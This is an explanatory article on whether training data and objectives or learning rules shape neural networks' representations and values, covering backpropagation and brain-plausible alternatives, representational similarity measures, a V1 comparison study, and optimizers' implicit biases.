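# Whether data and objectives or learning rules determine what neural networks represent and value

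## The claim, and the parts of training it separates

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does well at a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The network's knowledge and behavioral tendencies come from training rather than from programmers writing them in by hand, but researchers disagree about which part of training produces them.

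Many people in machine learning hold that the training data and objective determine nearly everything about what a network represents and values, and that the learning rule, the procedure for adjusting the weights, affects little besides speed. This matters for AI safety because human brains almost certainly do not adjust their connections in quite the way that AI companies adjust weights. If the learning rule hardly matters, this difference is a poor reason to expect an AI system trained on human writing to acquire values unlike ours. But if it matters a great deal, such a system may resemble us less than the shared data suggests.

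James Betker (2023) states the view most bluntly in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its layout, settings or optimizer. Betker had observed that models with quite different layouts arrived at the same point when given the same data, enough weights and enough training time. Large image generators built from convolutions (small filters that slide across a picture) produced the same images as generators built on the transformer, the layout that language models also use. Models that create a picture by removing noise also produced the same images as models that generate it piece by piece.

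Betker's post gives an experienced practitioner's impression and reports no measurements. Its conclusion is also broader than its comparisons. The examples vary the network architecture and the method of generating images, but not the optimizer, which the conclusion also covers. They all use gradient-based training, as practically all such models do. The similarity was in the images, so the networks may still have worked differently inside.

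Other writers make weaker claims. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis* calls data "by far the most important determinant" of a model's performance, assuming that people will adapt the rest of the set-up to suit the data. The post concedes that this fails when no algorithm can learn from the data. For example, nobody expects a network trained on endless solved examples of a hard logic puzzle to solve every such puzzle. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that most of what separates an image-reading transformer from a language model is the data. Pope also argued more broadly that a given learning process and a given body of data leave few degrees of freedom in the resulting mind. This claim holds the learning process fixed, so it doesn't imply that the process is unimportant. Pope even relied on a similarity between the learning processes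 of the brain and AI, which both combine a lot of prediction with a little reinforcement.

Two posts extend the view to values. Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argued that training data and training procedure matter more for a capable AI than transistors, gradient descent or transformers, and expected this to hold for values because values are built from concepts. Viteri recalled a paper claiming that gradient descent and the brain's learning end up doing the same thing, but could not find it. Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, wrote that "the data matters much more than the algorithm for what values you have", and guessed that data shape 80 to 90 percent or more of human values.

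### Five parts of one training run

A small network that reads handwritten digits can illustrate the parts of training that these writers separate. Its data are 60,000 scanned digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with a label from 0 to 9. Its architecture is the fixed layout of units and connections. Here, 784 inputs, one for each pixel, connect to 100 hidden units, which connect to ten outputs, one for each digit, for a total of 79,400 weights. The initialization is the set of values the weights have before training, usually small random numbers, so two runs with different random draws start as different networks. The objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises, in this case the gap between the ten outputs and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others.

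The learning rule is the procedure that turns data and an objective into changes to the weights. In nearly all networks now in use, it has two stages. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how much each weight affects the objective, and an optimizer then sets how far and in which direction to move the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient downhill, using a small batch of examples to compute it. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and Shampoo also accounts for interactions between weights.

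The dispute exists because the data and the objective leave much of a network's behavior undetermined. They constrain what the digit reader outputs for 60,000 images, but very many settings of its 79,400 weights would label all or nearly all of those images correctly and still give different outputs for a smudged 7 or a letter Q. Underdetermination means that solutions that satisfy the data and the objective equally well may differ elsewhere. Whatever makes a training process reach one such solution rather than another is its inductive bias. Architecture and initialization certainly contribute to that bias, but how much the learning rule adds is an open question.

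### Backpropagation, and why it looks implausible in a brain

Backpropagation is simple enough to follow by hand, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes it roughly as follows. Suppose the image shows a 3, and the network outputs 0.2 for "3", 0.8 for "8" and 0 for everything else. To produce these outputs, the network passed the pixel values forward through its layers. Each unit multiplied its inputs by their weights, added the results and passed the sum through a fixed curve, and the computer stored every unit's activity.

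The next step is to calculate the error at each output, which is the target minus the prediction. Here it is +0.8 for "3" and −0.8 for "8". These errors are then passed backward. A hidden unit's error is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight from that unit to that output. A hidden unit with a weight of 0.5 to "3" and −0.25 to "8" therefore has an error of 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.25) × (−0.8) = 0.6. (The full calculation also multiplies by the slope of the unit's curve, here taken as 1.) The positive sign means that more activity in this unit would have made the mistake smaller. Finally, each weight changes by the step size times the activity at its sending end times the error at its receiving end. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and the step size is 0.01, the weight from that pixel to this hidden unit rises by 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0054.

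In symbols, if *W* holds the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs and *e* the output errors, the hidden units' errors are *W*ᵀ*e*, where the raised T means that the same weights are used in reverse. A deeper network repeats this backward step layer by layer. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) contrasts this with the crudest alternative, nudging one weight, checking whether the objective improved, then moving on to the next. The digit reader would need 79,400 such trials for a single round of updates, whereas backpropagation computes all the updates from one forward and one backward pass.

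Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains do this, for three main reasons. The first is that the backward step needs symmetric weights. It reuses the 0.5 and the −0.25, but a synapse generally carries signals only one way, so a brain would need a return connection for each forward one and a way to keep their strengths equal as both change. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, though they are not always present, and their strengths would still have to match.

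The error signal is also global. The right change to a weight near the input depends on errors at the output and on every weight in between, whereas a synapse mostly has access to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Some brain chemicals act over long distances, but *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* reports that they are commonly believed not to be specific enough to give each neuron the error it would need.

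Backpropagation runs the network forward, stores its activities, and then runs it backward. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) objects to both the separate phases and the storage. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, argues that backpropagation also separates training from use in a way that brains probably do not. Bengio and colleagues had earlier noted, in *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (2015), that it is unclear where a brain would get its target outputs.

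These objections are weaker than they used to be. Whittington and Bogacz argue that recent models overturn a thirty-year-old dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortical circuit in which dedicated neurons carry the errors and learning runs continuously, without phases, while the whole network approximates backpropagation. The model makes testable predictions, but nobody has yet observed the cortex learning this way. Still, the possibility complicates any comparison between brains and AI. If the two encode the world alike, that could be because learning rules do not matter or because the brain's rule resembles backpropagation.

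### Rules that a synapse could follow

A biologically plausible rule is meant to need only signals that a synapse could have. Feedback alignment keeps the backward sweep but sends the errors through fixed random weights, *B*, instead of *W*ᵀ. Lillicrap and colleagues found in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that any *B* works as long as *e*ᵀ*WBe* is positive on average, which means that the teaching signal sent through *B* points within 90 degrees of the correct one. The method gets its name because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones during training. However, Amit observes in *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) that performance gets worse as networks get deeper.

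Predictive coding pairs each ordinary unit with a second unit that holds the difference between the first unit's activity and what a neighboring layer predicts for it. During learning, the input and the correct answer stay fixed while the activity between them settles. Each weight then changes using only the activity at its two ends. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed that these changes come close to those of backpropagation. Max and colleagues point out that the two match exactly only under extra assumptions.

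Hebbian learning is older and simpler. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, and its basic form uses no error signal or labels.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes the connection between two neurons according to which fires first, with differences of milliseconds affecting the result. The connection typically grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. Most researchers interpret this as a form of Hebbian learning that is sensitive to cause and effect, but Marblestone and colleagues also relay a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that neurons could encode errors in how fast their firing rates change. In that case, spike-timing-dependent plasticity would be another way of following the gradient.

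If a network trained with one of these rules resembles one trained with backpropagation, that is stronger evidence that the learning rule doesn't matter when the two rules compute very different updates. Whittington and Bogacz's predictive coding network computes nearly the same update as backpropagation, so it would be strange if it learned something very different.

### Where the parts run together

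The rules that differ most from backpropagation tend to change the objective as well. Oja's rule, for example, is a Hebbian rule with an added term that stops the weights from growing without limit. A single unit that follows it ends up tracking the first principal component of its inputs, the direction along which they vary most. Marblestone and colleagues explain that extracting principal components amounts to minimizing a reconstruction error, the loss from describing the inputs with fewer numbers. The rule therefore implies an objective. If someone trained the digit reader's hidden layer this way, the labels would not affect it, and the layer would describe how scans of digits vary whether or not that helps to tell a 3 from an 8. Any difference from the original network could come from either the new objective or the new rule.

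Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, makes the parts of training even harder to separate. If the digit reader got one point for each correct guess and was never told the right answer after a wrong one, it would have a different objective. If its guesses also determined which image came next, its data would be different too, and would depend on what it had already learned.

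Loose versions of the skeptical view become hard to test when they do not separate data from objectives. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis* counts rewards as data, so a change of objective can pass for a change of data. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, made a related point in the comments on Viteri's post, which had imagined giving an AI a human childhood. Byrnes replied that an environment is not training data until somebody specifies how situations turn into losses or rewards, and that a chess program placed in a loving home would learn only chess. Byrnes is right that the surroundings are not enough by themselves, but his objection does not address the case in which the objective is fixed and only the update rule changes.

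From here on, changing the learning rule means changing the update while keeping the data and objective the same. Replacing SGD with Shampoo qualifies, and so does replacing backpropagation with feedback alignment. Switching from labels to Oja's rule, or from text prediction to reinforcement learning, does not. Supervised predictive coding qualifies with a small reservation, because it adds error units and feedback connections. When the trained network makes a prediction, though, its ordinary units settle to the same values as in a standard network with the same weights.

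Neuroscientists make similar distinctions. In 2016, Marblestone and colleagues hypothesized that brains optimize cost functions (another name for objectives), that these functions differ between brain areas and over development, and that optimization happens within a specialized architecture. None of these hypotheses specifies a particular learning rule. They argue that many different mechanisms could do the optimizing, which is close to a mild version of the skeptical view, though they allow that some of the brain's mechanisms may go beyond backpropagation. Richards and colleagues, in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), listed learning rules as a separate component alongside objectives and architectures. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) describes a research program with four components: these three and training data.

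### Two claims, each in two strengths

The skeptical view contains two independent claims. The first is about representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode a network's inputs. In the digit reader, these are the activities of the 100 hidden units when the network receives an image. The strong form of the claim is that the learning rule doesn't affect representations at all. A weaker form allows some effect, but a small one compared with that of the data and the objective.

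The other claim is about values, the stable preferences that a system's choices express, including in situations unlike its training. An AI system that acts on people's behalf might have values in this sense, though a digit reader has no meaningful ones. Here too, the strong form says that the learning rule doesn't matter, and the weak form says that its effect is small compared with that of data and objectives. Noosphere89 defends the weak form, while Betker's "nothing else" would be the strong form, if it applies to values at all. Evidence about representations doesn't settle the claim about values, because two systems can share a concept of lying and differ over whether to lie.

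One well-controlled counterexample would refute a strong claim. The weak claims are harder to test because they compare the sizes of effects, so researchers have to vary the learning rule, vary the data or the objective, and measure both effects on the same scale. The result will also depend on which rules they try, since a small difference between SGD and Adam doesn't show that a less familiar rule would make little difference.

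Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, that the choice of optimizer changes what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. They want researchers to design learning rules that give networks particular properties, much as they now design architectures.

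## How similarity between representations is measured and what a score can show

Testing the claim about representations requires a numerical measure of how similar two systems' internal activity is. Comparing them unit by unit doesn't work. If two people train the digit reader from different random weights, there is no reason to expect hidden unit 17 to do the same job in both networks, and a brain has no numbered units to compare. Researchers therefore present the same images or sentences to both systems and record each system's activity in a table of numbers, *X* for one and *Y* for the other. Each table has a row for every input and a column for every unit. For brain scans, the columns are voxels, small cubes of tissue whose activity the scanner estimates.

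A similarity score reduces the two tables to a single number, and its designer must decide which differences should count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that researchers often regard as harmless: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the whole pattern of activity, scaling all of it by one factor, adding a constant to each unit, and remixing the units through any reversible linear map. A score that stays the same under one of these changes can't distinguish representations that differ only in that way, so the choice of measure partly determines which representations count as similar.

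### Five measures

In the formulas below, ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *A*.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with distances between inputs. For each pair of inputs *i* and *j*, it takes the dissimilarity *d*(*i*, *j*) of the two rows within one system, which can be the straight-line distance or one minus the correlation between the rows. The score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of dissimilarities:

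RSA = corr(*d*ₓ(*i*, *j*), *d*ᵧ(*i*, *j*)), taken over all pairs of inputs.

If a scanned 3 and a scanned 8 lie close together in one network and far apart in the other, the score falls.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of structure through products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. After subtracting each unit's average, the linear version is

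CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

which runs from 0 to 1.

Linear prediction is the usual method for comparing a model with a brain. The researcher looks for weights *W* that turn the model's activity *X* into the brain's activity *Y*, and then checks the predictions on inputs left out of the fit. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) gives the standard form, which is to choose the *W* that minimizes

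‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, or the share of variance that the prediction explains. Unlike the other measures here, it has a direction, because *X* may predict *Y* well while *Y* predicts *X* badly.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one system's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible:

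Procrustes distance = the minimum of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all rotations and reflections *Q*.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that it behaves like an ordinary distance, so if *A* is close to *B* and *B* is close to *C*, *A* can't be far from *C*. The raw version depends on the overall scale of the activity, but *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes an angular version that does not.

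Overlap of nearest neighbors uses only local information. For each input *i*, let *N*ₓ(*i*) be the *k* inputs closest to it in one system and *N*ᵧ(*i*) the *k* closest in the other. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

overlap = the average over *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*.

It doesn't matter how far away the neighbors are, or how the more distant inputs are arranged.

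### The same output with different distances

A small network shows how much these choices matter. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden units that copy them, so its hidden activity is (*x*₁, *x*₂). Its readout weights are (1, 1), so its output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the hidden activity to (10*x*₁, *x*₂) and the readout weights to (0.1, 1), but the output is still *x*₁ + *x*₂ for every input.

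The rescaling changes the distances between the network's hidden activities. In the original, the activity for (0, 0) is 1 away from that for (1, 0) and 1 away from that for (0, 1), and the last two are 1.41 apart. After the rescaling, these distances are 10, 1 and 10.05. Comparing the two versions on just these three inputs gives the following scores for each measure.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score between the two versions |
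|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | Reordering, rotation, reflection, constant shifts, one overall scale factor | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | As for RSA | 0.80 |
| Linear prediction, no penalty | Any reversible linear remix of the predicting system, and constant shifts | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, angular version, centered | As for RSA | 33 degrees apart (0 is a perfect match) |
| Nearest neighbors, *k* = 1 | Anything that leaves each input's nearest neighbor in place | 1.00 or 0.67, depending on how one breaks a tie |

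Two networks that compute the same thing can look identical or only moderately alike, depending on the measure. Some researchers think a good measure should treat them as identical, since the next layer can undo any reversible linear transformation of a layer's units. Kornblith and colleagues disagree for two reasons. First, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, a measure that ignores all such transformations gives practically any representation the same score. Second, scale carries information about training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large directions of variation. A measure that discards scale would miss this similarity.

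Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with one hidden layer. If *W*₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and *W*₂ the readout weights, then replacing them with *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves the output unchanged. The rescaling above is the case in which *Q* multiplies one unit by 10. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly. They did much the same to a nonlinear digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units. Its hidden activities for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, and it gave every training image the same label as before.

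They also let networks drift at random among solutions that fit the data equally well, and scored their similarity along the way. For the least constrained solutions, RSA scores varied unpredictably even when both networks computed the same function. Linear prediction scores were only slightly higher on average when the networks computed the same function, and depended more on how constrained each solution was.

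These results show that such representations are possible, but training may never produce one like the elephant. Braun and colleagues found that it would be ruled out if the network had to keep working while small random errors disturbed its weights, because the best solutions would then all share one structure of similarities, fixed by the data. The damage from such errors grows with the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared readout weights. For the three inputs above, that sum is 4 in the original network and about 102 in the rescaled one. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not fix the similarities in this way. So two learning rules that both favor small activities and weights could reach similar representations, while a rule without this preference could reach a different one and perform just as well. The proofs concern the set of possible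 solutions and assume no particular learning rule.

### Simple features take up most of the variance

Ordinary training creates large differences in scale on its own. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of strings of 32 zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were noise. The networks computed both features perfectly on new strings, so both mattered equally to the task.

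*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a later review of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5 percent. The network still used the weaker signal. When the researchers pushed the hidden activity along the direction for the hard feature, the network's outputs for that feature flipped and its outputs for the easy one stayed the same, except under extremely large pushes.

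The imbalance has at least two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to keep a larger share of the representation. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. The imbalance disappeared when networks were trained on the hard feature first and the analysis counted every pattern relevant to it.

An imbalance like this can make both high and low similarity scores misleading. Under RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. So if two learning rules produce networks with a high similarity score, the networks may share only the easy features, while networks with a low score may have learned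 the same hard function in different ways.

The learning rule can affect the imbalance. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, Lampinen and colleagues found large gaps in favor of the easy feature with every optimizer they tried. With moderate dropout, networks trained to convergence with Adam slightly favored the hard feature, while those trained with SGD still favored the easy one. The optimizer thus affected representation even though the networks had learned both features, but this effect appeared only in small networks and only at the end of training.

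### An untrained network's lead that came from normalization

In brain data, the component that accounts for most of the variance may have little to do with the content of the images. Several groups had reported that networks with random weights match the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, at least as well as trained networks do, which would suggest that the resemblance comes largely from architecture and little from learning. Nils Leutenegger also reported that untrained networks did better in an April 2026 comparison of four learning rules. That November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced this advantage to a convention for normalizing the brain data.

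The analysis used two collections of functional MRI scans. In the THINGS collection, three people each saw 720 pictures of objects in a single session. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people saw 515 photographs three times each, over up to 30 sessions. Under RSA with correlation distance, an untrained network scored 0.030 higher on THINGS than the same network trained with backpropagation. All the scores were low, between 0.008 and 0.053.

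Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost any picture. This common pattern, called the mean profile, can dominate the correlation between responses to two images. Suppose two images evoke opposite patterns in three voxels, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which have a correlation of −1. Adding a mean profile of (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), which have a correlation of 0.985, although the straight-line distance between them is unchanged. When the mean profile is left in, correlation distance depends mostly on how strongly each response follows that profile, and in V1 that strength tracks the amount of contrast in the picture.

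The networks' units also have a mean profile. Both networks matched the strength of the brain's responses about equally well, but response strength dominated the untrained network's distances more. Leaving the profile in the brain data made response strength dominate the brain's distances too, and the untrained network scored higher. When Leutenegger removed the session's mean profile from the THINGS data, the untrained network's lead fell from 0.030 to 0.005. With completely unnormalized data, the lead rose to 0.100.

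The second dataset provided a stronger test. Under its standard normalization, which removes each session's mean, the untrained network scored lower. Before loading the raw data, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that the untrained network would score higher on them. It did so by 0.116, and it led in all eight people. Removing the structure due to response strength from both sides of the comparison left it 0.009 behind.

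Ridge regression avoids the problem because it fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the mean profile. In a ridge analysis planned in advance, the trained network scored higher for all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and in all five training runs on THINGS. Networks trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity also scored at least 0.018 below the backpropagation network on THINGS.

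Leutenegger also ran 28 distinct versions of the RSA analysis. On THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, clearly behind in 9, and neither in 14, so someone who ran only one version could have found it clearly ahead or clearly behind. On the Natural Scenes Dataset with standard normalization, it was clearly ahead in none and clearly behind in 13.

The successful prediction on a second dataset makes normalization a convincing explanation for most of the untrained network's original lead. However, with straight-line distances, which the mean profile can't affect, the network still led by 0.023 on THINGS. Nobody has explained this remaining lead, and it did not appear in the other dataset. Of 88 predictions recorded in advance, 24 failed, and Leutenegger already knew some results before running the main THINGS analysis.

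The trained network's advantage is also modest. Two simple maps of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. In one ridge comparison on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the maps scored 0.417, against 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. If such simple maps predict V1 better than a trained network does, V1 scores from these data can provide little evidence about the learning rule.

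### Testing representations by behavior

Another way to compare a model with a person is to find inputs that the model treats as the same and check whether the person does too. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with a natural image and recorded the activity it produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The result is a model metamer, which looks different from the original but which the network processes almost identically from that stage on. If human perception discards the same information as the network, people should still recognize the object in the metamer.

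Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten standard vision networks into 16 categories. People easily recognized metamers from early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. Three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well models predict neural responses. Across a larger set of models, the recognizability of metamers did not correlate significantly with either that benchmark or how well the models predicted human brain scans, and results with RSA were similar.

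Other networks also usually failed to recognize metamers made from a standard network's late layers, so much of what each network discards is specific to that network. The networks differed in architecture and sometimes in objective, but all learned by gradient descent. This complicates comparisons of learning rules, because a mismatch between a brain and one network may be due to quirks of that network rather than its learning rule. Adversarial training, which changes the data by adding images altered to fool the network, made metamers easier for people to recognize, but still harder than natural images.

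A model that only copied its input would pass the metamer test, since its metamers would look like the originals, so passing proves little by itself. Researchers also can't adjust an image to match activity inside a person's brain as they can with a network, although *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by human feedback.

Changing the inputs can expose differences without access to internal activity. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. On images like those in training, the network was right 99.95 percent of the time and people about 88 percent. The network still worked when the outlines had more edges, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or color. More than one rule fit the training images,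 so high accuracy on similar images could not show which one the network had learned.

### Why scores are still useful, and what they leave out

Researchers can accept all of this and still defend similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that the easy features that dominate a score do help produce the network's behavior. A network trained on both features resembles one trained on the easy feature alone because the two networks partly do the same thing. Scores can also recover known facts. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA correctly matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initial weights, which several earlier measures failed to do.

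Avoiding misreadings of a similarity score depends in large part on good baselines. Scoring an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from the inputs and the architecture. In the experiments with easy and hard features, a simple linear readout could recover the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. A score therefore supports a claim about learning only to the extent that it exceeds the untrained network's score. That baseline can itself depend on how the untrained network is set up. Leutenegger compared two untrained versions of one network that differed only in the stored averages and variances of their normalization layers. In one person's data, their scores differed by 0.047 under RSA but by only 0.002 under ridge regression. Calibration is just as important for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal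 that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world.

A comparison of learning rules needs a baseline beyond an untrained network. Two networks trained with the same rule will differ if they start from different random weights. A difference between networks trained with different rules can be attributed to the rules only if it is larger than this variation.

Using several measures helps because they fail in different circumstances, as the rescaled network and the V1 data both show. Some scores also have mathematical support. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized representations limits the average difference between the results of linear readouts from them. But representations with a small average difference can still differ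 in one important feature. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that synthetic data can score close to 1 against neural recordings, under CKA or simple linear regression, without encoding the information needed for the task in the same way as the recordings. The score at which that information becomes readable also varies between measures, so 0.8 on one can't be compared with 0.8 on another.

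Interventions provide stronger evidence. If changing a pattern of activity changes behavior in the expected way, the pattern helps cause that behavior. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose which patterns to change, so they may never test a weak but important one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behavior.

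A perfect similarity score doesn't show how a system uses its representation to make choices, because the five formulas include the activities *X* and *Y* but not the readout weights. In the small network above, changing the readout from (1, 1) to (1, −1) doesn't change the hidden activity, so every measure still gives a perfect score. But the output now falls as *x*₂ rises. If the system made choices based on this output, it would avoid some of the things it used to seek.

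## Theory: which solution a learning rule picks when many fit the data

A model with only two weights can show how the learning rule can change what a model learns. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with a target of 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example perfectly, since any pair with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 does.

Suppose both weights start at zero. The model predicts 0, so its error is 5. Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and then to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. The error halves with every step. The second weight moves twice as far as the first because its input is twice as large, so the weights end at (1, 2).

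Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, which makes it a simple stand-in for Adam. Both weights rise together until they reach (5/3, 5/3). Another rule changes only the weight with the steepest gradient. Here that is always the second weight, so the model ends at (0, 2.5), a sparse solution (one with some weights at zero).

| Rule | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 4) | Prediction for (1, 0) | What the solution keeps as small as possible |
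|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 | The sum of the squared weights |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 10 | 1.67 | The largest single weight |
| Steepest weight only | (0, 2.5) | 10 | 0 | The sum of the weights' sizes |

All three rules reach zero loss with the same data and objective. They also give the same output for (2, 4), which is a multiple of the training input. Their outputs for (1, 0) differ because the training example fixes only one combination of the two weights, leaving the rule to determine the rest. Adding a second example, (1, 0) with a target of 1, would leave the weights (1, 2) as the only solution, so any rule that fit both examples would reach it. A test containing only multiples of the input (1, 2) would show no difference between the rules, however many inputs it included.

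The solution also depends on the starting point. If gradient descent began at (3, 0), it would end at (3.4, 0.8) and predict 3.4 for (1, 0), a bigger change than either switch of learning rule produced. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) treat the initial weights as a separate source of inductive bias.

### Biases that nobody wrote into the objective

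The preference for small weights in this example is an implicit bias, meaning that it comes from the training procedure and does not appear in the objective. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several such results for larger models. Gradient descent tends toward small weights when the loss is the squared error. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, it approaches the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The bias therefore depends on both the learning rule and the objective.

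The step size can rule out some solutions by itself. Suppose that near a minimum the loss is ½*aw*², where *a* is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*a*. If *a* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and *w* moves away from the minimum. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature is above 20.

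Real networks come close to this limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, describes experiments in which the highest curvature rises during training to about 2/η and then hovers there. It also describes work that modeled the whole path of several optimizers, on realistic networks, as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. Changing the optimizer or its settings can therefore act like changing the objective, even though the written objective stays the same.

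Gradient descent also learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activation functions. Simon and colleagues report that small initial weights, extra layers and noisier batches all strengthen this tendency. Only the noise is part of the learning rule as defined here, so even this well-understood bias of gradient descent depends partly on the initial weights and the architecture.

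### What each rule sends to the hidden layers

These results mostly concern variants of gradient descent. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) develops a theory that also covers biologically plausible rules. The theory describes networks with one output as the number of units in each hidden layer grows toward infinity. In that limit, the behavior of individual units averages out, so equations for the whole population can predict how training will go.

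In their set-up, every rule trains the last layer of weights with its true gradient. For the earlier layers, the change in a weight is proportional to

Δ × *s* × (activity of the sending unit),

where Δ is the error at the output and *s* is the rule's estimate of how much the receiving unit affects the output. Bordelon and Pehlevan call *s* the pseudo-gradient, and the rules differ only in how they compute it. In the table below, *s*₊ is the pseudo-gradient of the next layer up. The first three rules also multiply by the slope of the unit's curve, which the table leaves out.

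| Rule | Pseudo-gradient *s* for a hidden layer | Layers that contribute when hidden activity stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | *W*ᵀ*s*₊, with the current forward weights *W* | All of them |
| Feedback alignment | *Bs*₊, with fixed weights *B* that have correlation ρ with the initial *W*ᵀ | All, but each step down from the last hidden layer multiplies the contribution by ρ |
| Direct feedback alignment | A fixed random vector | The last hidden layer only |
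| Error-modulated Hebbian | Δ × the layer's own activity | The last hidden layer only |

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each layer without passing it through the layers in between. The error-modulated Hebbian rule is Hebbian learning that gives more weight to examples on which the network makes larger errors. Its pseudo-gradient already contains the output error Δ, so the full weight change contains Δ². The change in the hidden layers therefore depends on the size of the error but not its direction, so an output that is 2 too high produces the same change as one that is 2 too low.

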